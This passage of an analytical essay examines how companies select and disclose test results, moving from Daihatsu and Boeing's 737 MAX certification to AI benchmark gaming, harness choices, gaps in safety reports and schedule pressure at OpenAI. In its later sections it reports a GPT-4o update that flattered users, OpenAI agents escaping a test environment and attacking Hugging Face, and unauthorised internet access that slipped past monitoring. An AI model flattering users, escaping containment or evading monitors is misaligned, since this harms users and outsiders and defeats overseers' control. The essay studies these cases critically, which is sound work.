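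Later tests suggest that this was often the case. Japan's transport ministry checked the models then in production and found that nearly all met the safety standards. Daihatsu recalled more than 300,000 cars of an older design because a fault could hinder rescuers after a side impact. The ministry also withdrew approval from three small trucks because the misconduct was so serious. Toyota said it knew of no accidents linked to the irregularities.

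These results don't justify the original approvals, because when the engineers signed the papers, nobody had the evidence that later cleared most of the cars. The results do show that a rigged test can conceal a good product as well as a bad one. A whistleblower rather than a disaster prompted this inquiry, so the case is an example of selective testing that apparently did little physical harm.

### Boeing's assumption about pilots

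The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Congressional investigators identified this as a weakness, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

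American rules require manufacturers to classify each possible failure by the severity of its effects. The more severe the class, the more analysis the manufacturer must do and the less it may rely on a single part. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem within seconds and use an existing checklist for a stabiliser that moves by itself.

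The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would trigger MCAS. That fault also makes the control column shake and produces conflicting speed and altitude readings. The crews who died faced these effects and the stabiliser movement at the same time. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS activated more than twenty times. Indonesia's investigators added that Boeing had considered repeated activations no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct each of them.

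Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, while federal guidance assumed four seconds. Boeing did not report this result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes called that inexcusable, but accepted that no rule had required Boeing to share it.

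Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) attributes the pressure on costs and the production schedule to competition with the new Airbus A320neo. Airlines that already flew 737s wanted their pilots to move to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required them. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In 2016 Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speed, and some of the FAA officials who decided on training did not learn of the change.

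Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had met the certification rules, and an expert panel appointed by the transport department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process. The House committee thought this showed a problem with the rules. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), it blamed faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of transparency by managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, so it lacks the authority of a judge's findings or a bipartisan agreement.

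The criminal cases left the question of intent partly open. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, whose lawyers argued that engineers had withheld information from him too. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Employees who answer to two masters

Boeing pays the employees who approve some of its work on the FAA's behalf, and it makes decisions about their careers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes a survey of these employees that Boeing ran in 2016, while it was developing the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

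The survey was done before the crashes, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers. But it covered people working on several of Boeing's aircraft, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Engineers who felt pressure may also have resisted it. The survey therefore can't show how many approvals changed because of pressure, or whether anyone approved MCAS because of it. It does show that Boeing had a warning about its own checking system before the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

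The FAA sometimes decided in Boeing's favour after its own inspectors had recommended otherwise, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

### What a certifier could have checked

The evidence of intent is strongest at Arconic and Kingspan, where employees recorded both the bad result and the decision to hide it. Celotex's extra boards are nearly as strong evidence, since nobody would add them by accident and then omit them from every brochure by mistake. Daihatsu's engineers knew they were breaking the rules, though they may have believed their cars were safe. Intent is harder to infer from Boeing's simulator tests. An engineer who assumed that pilots would react in four seconds would have had no obvious reason to simulate a confusing cockpit, so an honest mistake would have left the same gap in the tests as a deliberate choice.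 The promised discount shows that the assumption was convenient for Boeing, but not that the engineers held it for that reason.

A certifier can catch a bad test without proving that the company meant to deceive. The BBA could have asked Kingspan for the date of its test and the recipe of the foam it tested, then checked a board from a warehouse against that recipe. BRE could have photographed every layer of Celotex's wall and put the pictures in its report. The ministry could have bought Daihatsu cars from dealers and crashed them, much as road tests exposed Volkswagen. These checks cost money, but they don't require access to private files.

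Arconic's failed test was harder to find. The BBA relied on a contract that required disclosure, but it did not suspend the certificate when Arconic stopped answering. The BBA had already arranged for CSTB, which held all the results, to report serious problems at the factory, but had not asked it for fire test results as well.

The FAA depended on Boeing's engineers to explain what the software did and which failures mattered. It didn't need Boeing's fees or fear losing its business, so paying for the checks from a central fund, as Gujarat did, would not have solved the problem. A regulator with its own specialists could have asked what else happens in the cockpit when the sensor fails, and then required a simulator test with all the alarms on. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and makes it an offence for their supervisors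 to interfere with employees who act for the FAA. The FAA still needs enough in-house expertise to notice when a manufacturer's disclosures leave out an important test.

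## What AI developers' published scores and safety reports leave out

The FAA could refuse Boeing a certificate until the company ran another test, but AI developers can generally release a model without one. Most outsiders therefore judge a model by what its developer publishes, mainly benchmark scores in the launch announcement and safety results in the system card. Selection has been measured best on a benchmark that has little to do with safety, because that benchmark runs in public and outsiders could watch some of the trials.

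### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena is a website, launched in 2023, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry method, which, unlike a simple win rate, accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. On Arena's scale, voters should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time if it leads by 100 points, and about 52% of the time if it leads by 17.

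Developers could also enter unreleased models under made-up names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025 and used the models' replies about their own identity to trace the anonymous entries to their makers. They found 10 from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, Meta had 43. No academic laboratory had any. Developers did not have to publish these scores, so Meta could put forward whichever variant did best.

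Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so they simulated Meta's gain instead of measuring it. They drew variants from a family with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best one. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

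A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on how much luck can raise the best score. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. After 3,000 votes, the excess would be about 13 points. Luck alone would add 100 points to the best of ten only if each variant had received about 30 votes.

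But Meta's variants probably differed in quality. The variants in the simulation do too, so part of the gain there comes from finding a better model. LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable as long as the variant that wins the most votes is also the one people will get, which was not the case with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to please human voters. LMArena then added the publicly released version to the site. Kingspan similarly advertised a fire test of a foam it did not sell, though Meta had at least put "Experimental" in its entry's name.

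Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy themselves. In March 2025 they entered two copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them on the leaderboard. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their margins of error overlapped. But a developer who can publish the higher-scoring of two copies gains several places from that noise. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 38 points, so voters probably did prefer one of the larger model's two variants.

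Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with Meta on the leaderboard. LMArena also denies favouring large developers. It says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could enter as many variants as the site could handle. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all entered for their experiment, and say they learned of private testing only when they asked LMArena about something else.

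Developers can also use private entries to collect visitors' prompts and train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI judge rather than human voters scored that test. Even so, the result resembles what happened when manufacturers strengthened their cars only on the side that IIHS crashed.

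### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and to limit developers to a few variants at a time, such as three. LMArena chose to collect fresh votes instead. Under its September rules (LMArena, 2025), a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers models offered on the site shortly before their full release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ.

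New votes are a good way to correct for luck, for the same reason that retesting a winner on new questions is. If Arena averages 2,000 new votes with the 1,000 old ones, an excess of 22 points would fall to about 7, and later votes would reduce it further. But new votes can't correct for a developer tuning its model to please Arena's visitors, because the new voters have much the same tastes.

They also don't show how many variants lost. The version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* in force in late October 2026 still lets developers test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. But once a test of a model already on the market has begun, nobody can stop it. This rule removes the choice of when to stop, one of the five choices in the pump example.

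### Two scores on the same day

Even when all the results are public, developers can also mislead readers by choosing which one to headline. ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple video games without instructions. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal, and it scores better if it needs few moves compared with people. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can see, use and remember.

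The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own memory management features, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each setting for how much the model reasons.

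| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

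The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its second paragraph. Its results table lists that figure beside 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, from its competitor Anthropic. The table omits the 62.7%, and only a footnote explains that OpenAI used its own harness for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. The outlet admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures. It also reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

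OpenAI had a serious argument for its choice of harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) showed that the foundation's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products, so the higher score may be the better guide to what customers will get. OpenAI made this argument publicly about five weeks before it released Astra, although by then it knew which harness gave the higher scores.

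ARC Prize accepts that each harness has a reasonable purpose. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. The foundation now labels and reports both results, and it declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence. But it also contributed to the headline, because OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, a finding that came from the Provider Adapter runs.

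OpenAI's argument justifies showing the 99.9% score, but not putting it in a table beside scores from a different harness. A reader who saw only the table would have overestimated Astra's lead over both other models.

Smaller choices affected other figures. OpenAI notes under its tables that each score is the maximum at any effort level, a small case of best-of-N selection. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, this added only 1.3 points to the score at maximum effort. According to The Next Web, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures after publishing the announcement. Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, said that scores routinely shift in the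 last hours before a launch because the model, the harness and the grading are all still changing. The edits fit either explanation, and some favoured Anthropic's models.

### When a low score is better for business

Developers benefit from high scores on most benchmarks. On a test of dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or planning a chemical attack, a low score is more convenient because it lets the developer release the model sooner or with fewer safeguards. A developer could therefore use its best harness for the launch announcement and a bare one for the safety tests, and both sets of results would be accurate. The difference could be large, since two settings were enough to triple a score in OpenAI's July experiment.

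That experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this in a safety test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes some cautious choices that instead make the model look more dangerous. OpenAI ran each exercise in a set of hacking tests 16 times and scored the model on its best set of runs. When judging whether the model had crossed a danger threshold in biology, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, in case the model had refused questions it could answer.

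Most developers of the leading models publish a safety framework, so outsiders can compare the tests a company promised with the tests it reported. A well-known early dispute concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened an experimental version to the public in late March 2025 but published no model card until mid-April, so for about three weeks people could use the model but not read about its safety tests. Google said it had tested the model for safety before release and would publish a card when the model was no longer experimental. Outsiders could not tell from the delay alone whether the tests had been thorough, or even whether Google had finished them.

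### Google's two answers

A similar question came up on 12 February 2026, when Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher describes the dispute that followed in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses several developers of breaking their promises, so she is not a neutral source. She quotes Google's framework as promising new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

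The group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Under the first answer, Google had no need for new tests, while under the second, it had run some but readers could not see the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of mathematics, programming, physics and chemistry, including olympiad problems, but no safety tests. The previous generation of Deep Think had its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

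A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think was already running on 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet announced. If she is right, Google's first answer was wrong, but her evidence is mainly the timing. The jump from 31.1% to 84.6% overstates the effect of the update, because some of it probably comes from the extra thinking time that any version of Deep Think gets.

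The promise Gallagher quotes is to evaluate an update, not to publish the results, so Google could have kept it without anyone outside the company being able to check whether it had.

### A test that OpenAI did not have

The other dispute of February 2026 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, meaning capable enough to remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. The Midas Project argued that this rating also required safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

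Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

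Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's top score on a benchmark of autonomous work. The argument mattered legally because a California law in force since January requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

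OpenAI disclosed most of what its critics used against it, but it treated two kinds of doubt differently. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold for hacking, but that it could not rule this out and would therefore assume it. It had no definitive test of autonomy either, yet there it assumed that the model fell short. The missing test of autonomy counted in favour of going ahead, as the missing cold test did before the Challenger launch. OpenAI had more evidence than NASA did, since the results of its substitute tests matched its experts' judgment. But the company also chose the substitutes, and its conclusion meant that it did not have to add safeguards.

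In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the same critics told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September. Astra was a much later model than GPT-5.3-Codex, so its rating doesn't show that the earlier model's rating was wrong.

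### A threshold of 50%

xAI had a framework with an unusually clear rule. According to Gallagher, the August 2025 version said that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold did not apply because the model was meant for programming. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

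xAI published the awkward figure, so readers could judge the explanation for themselves. The 49% is harder to interpret. In Gujarat, hundreds of readings just below the legal limit, together with independent repeats, exposed false reports. A single score just under the line could easily be honest. To learn more, an outsider would need to know how many versions of Grok 4.1 xAI had tried on MASK, and what the others scored.

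The result of comparing a developer's promises with its reports also depends on which document the promises come from. Gallagher writes that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner compliance document for the Californian law instead of submitting its detailed safety policy. The compliance document defines levels of risk but does not tie them to binding safeguards. An auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably find that the company had complied, because Anthropic promises so little in it.

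### Audits of many reports

Disputes about single releases can't show how common omissions are, since watchdogs pick the cases that look worst. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined several public collections of AI test results into one database of about 102,000 scores, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They then checked how much information came with each score.

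Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format, the limit on answer length, or the setting that controls how random the answers are. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders had given 16.6% of these details and the developers none. Some details may be missing only from the database, which depends on what volunteers and automatic tools extract from the original reports. But the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much one unreported setting can matter.

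In 98.2% of cases, only one party had published a score for a given model on a given benchmark, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed about half the time by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues set. An isolated score can therefore depend heavily on who ran the test and how. People may be more likely to retest a score they doubt, though, so this doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

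The audit covers only published scores, so it reveals a lot about missing details but cannot show how many safety tests a developer promised and then left out. Reuel and colleagues note that these gaps are extremely hard to define because developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations.

A stricter standard exists for one kind of safety test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and drew up a list of questions for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Several of the questions bear directly on selection:

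- Which exact version of the model did the developer test, and which safeguards were active?
- How many times did the developer run the test, and how uncertain is the result?
- What happened under other test conditions?
- Which results would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer write this down in advance?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before the release, and did they disagree?

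A reader can use the questions to grade a report. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up report, so their example does not show how well real developers do. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex would earn partial credit. For example, OpenAI gives the number of questions in several of its biology tests and describes the experts whose scores it used for comparison. But McCaslin and colleagues say that a good grade is evidence of clear reporting rather than good testing. A developer could also answer every question about the tests it reports and still leave out a test that went badly.

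### Before and after safeguards

Two honest tests of the same model can give opposite impressions if safeguards are active in only one of them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should test what a model can do before they add safeguards, and again afterwards to see whether the safeguards work. Developers need the first test to learn how much harm would follow if someone got around the safeguards, and the second to learn how easy it is to get harmful help from the released model.

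The comparison covered reports on several models that are now old. OpenAI published results for o1 both with and without its full safeguards. Anthropic tested versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, but gave no results with the full safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1, saying that it had not detected a meaningful benefit to attackers, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests of R1.

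Bowen and colleagues also ran a small trial. They asked four models chemistry questions that could be relevant to weapons but looked harmless, then turned the questions into openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. A report would have had to include both the knowledge scores and the refusal rates to distinguish o1 from the other two models.

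Some developers now report more. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reported hacking scores measured without the public version's safeguards, and said that the public version would refuse the more advanced tasks. Such scores could mislead readers, who may think they describe the product they can buy. The announcement avoids this by stating the test condition next to the results.

### What a missing result can mean

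When a system card has no result for some danger, the developer may never have run the test, may have run it and withheld the result, or may have decided it was irrelevant to the model. Readers usually can't tell which from the published record. Google's first answer about Deep Think suggested that it had considered the test irrelevant, and its second suggested that it had withheld results. Readers could not have guessed either from the published documents alone.

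Withholding a result can also be responsible. If a report detailed which steps in making a pathogen a model can explain well, it would help people who want to make one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that in such cases the developer should give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers would then at least know that the result exists and that someone outside the company has seen it.

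Turner and colleagues could sort missing antidepressant trials by their results because the companies had registered every trial with the FDA beforehand. The nearest public equivalent to that registry for AI is the safety framework, but these frameworks mostly list risks and thresholds rather than individual tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, names four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. A developer that promises to assess cybersecurity could run one test or thirty, so outsiders have no fixed number of tests to compare with the number published.

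A developer can clear up much of this with a sentence. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained that it had run only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark because of technical problems setting up the rest. The model scored 90% on those 34. If it had failed all six missing challenges, the score would have been about 77%, and if it had passed them all, about 92%. Readers have to trust the company's explanation for the omission, but they can work out how much it could have changed the score.

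## Accounts of pressure on AI developers' own testing

A developer's reports may explain why a test is missing, but they seldom record what its staff discussed before the launch. Some of those discussions have become public through a company's review of its own mistake, a resignation, leaked emails and anonymous interviews. Nearly all of these accounts concern OpenAI, so they are of little use for comparing it with its rivals.

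### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noticed over the weekend and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. On 2 May it published a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the update got through its checks.

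The update did well on most of the automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, and in an A/B test in which a small number of users tried it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with deliberate misuse, but flattery can harm users who aren't trying to misuse the model. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

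OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models' behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release checks did not yet include their work.

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and the A/B test also counted thumbs-ups, among other signs that users were happy. Flattery could therefore raise the model's score in both training and the test, much as Meta's customised entry did well with voters on Chatbot Arena.

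OpenAI also has experts who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that the updated model felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. They had no figures to support their doubts, and neither did the people who had doubts on the evening before the Challenger launch. The test numbers were good, and OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

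Hindsight makes the experts' warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happens often, a company that always acted on its testers' unease would hold back many good updates.

OpenAI had access to all the records and nothing to gain by falsely reporting a missing test, so its review is strong evidence that the test was missing. The review is weaker evidence about motives, because OpenAI wrote it under public criticism, did not identify who made the decision, and mentioned no deadline. Nothing in it suggests that anyone avoided a sycophancy test for fear of the result. A likelier explanation is that pleasing users was a commercial goal that shaped both training and testing.

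After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was its testers' judgement.

### The author of the safety reports

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

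Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, finding its problems in use and then strengthening the safeguards. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says this worked well for chatbots but is not nearly safe enough for AI agents that take actions in the world. He wants AI companies to work more like airports, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. In a passage that the newsletter thezvi reprints, he says that, as far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

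He also said that he could have stayed and pressed for changes, but that the pace of building and testing systems left him and his colleagues little time for anything else, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. He told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about its models while continuing to train and release them (Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026)).

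Robinson's criticism is mostly about pace and culture, and he does not base it on any particular test that OpenAI skipped. It is a different complaint from selective disclosure, because a company that hides bad results doesn't publish warnings about its own models. If he is right, the safety reports' limited effect was a bigger problem than anything they left out.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models' abilities within what it can control and protect, and that it interrupts training or delays a release if necessary, according to Mint. But Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the core of Robinson's criticism, about the lack of professional safety engineering, was "substantial and correct", as thezvi reports.

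Robinson's account is more credible because he put his name to it and gave up a senior job. He also hired a public relations firm, though he says the decision to speak out was his own. Jan Leike, who had jointly led another OpenAI safety team, resigned in May 2024 over a similar concern, that safety had come second to products. But employees who are content with their company's testing rarely resign and publish essays about it, so these resignations can't show what most of the staff think. A better sign of wider concern is that hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the government for rules to slow AI development, according to Infobae, though the letter was about the speed of the whole industry rather than the quality of OpenAI's tests.

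### Emails about a release date

A New York Times article from late September 2026, republished by DT Next, described internal emails the newspaper had seen. Two OpenAI employees had written to senior executives because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

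These messages are more direct evidence of schedule pressure than Robinson's essay, because someone asked for a specific precaution and received an answer about the release date. But readers have to rely on the newspaper's summary, which does not name the executives who replied or quote their answer. The rest of the exchange might make the answer look better or worse. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

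OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The article contains no direct answer from him about the emails.

The employees complained about how safely OpenAI ran its tests, not about which tests it chose. The executives wanted the tests to go ahead, and nothing in the article suggests that they wanted to avoid a bad result. The people most at risk also differed from those in most of the earlier cases, because a badly contained AI test can harm outsiders before the product is on sale, whereas a badly chosen fire test endangers the people who later live behind the wall.

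Poor monitoring can also make test results look better than they are. If nobody is watching when a model gets onto the internet without permission, the log will show an ordinary test. After one of its models got past new safeguards in September, OpenAI reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. Unlike the pump engineer, who removed the slow shut-offs from the log, OpenAI had not deleted these failures, but they were still missing from its count.

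It is harder to say whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It might have helped OpenAI notice the attack sooner. But the safeguards that failed in September were ones OpenAI added after the attack.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person testing OpenAI's next model, o3, called the change "reckless". OpenAI was in a race with Google, Meta and xAI, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

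Another complaint, from a former technical employee, comes closer to selective testing. The employee objected that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, and then released a later version. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Wintech and NHBC needed to ask Kingspan a similar question, whether the tested sample matched the product.

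Another complaint was about fine-tuning, extra training on a narrow subject that testers use to find out how dangerous a model could become if someone were determined to misuse it. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that the older GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models (The Decoder), which readers most needed to know about.

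Fortune (2024) describes a similar dispute about o1, an earlier OpenAI model. Many staff reportedly thought it was not ready, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed for the launch to improve OpenAI's reputation as a leader in AI. If this is accurate, OpenAI clearly put its reputation ahead of its staff's advice. However, "not ready" can mean unreliable or unfinished as well as unsafe.

Anonymous accounts are hard to weigh, because readers don't know what each source saw or whether they hold a grudge. But employees have good reasons to stay anonymous. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The dismissals would make most people careful about talking to a journalist, though they don't show that the company was punishing criticism.

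### Could automation explain the shorter tests?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient, but it did not insist that they took as long as before. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

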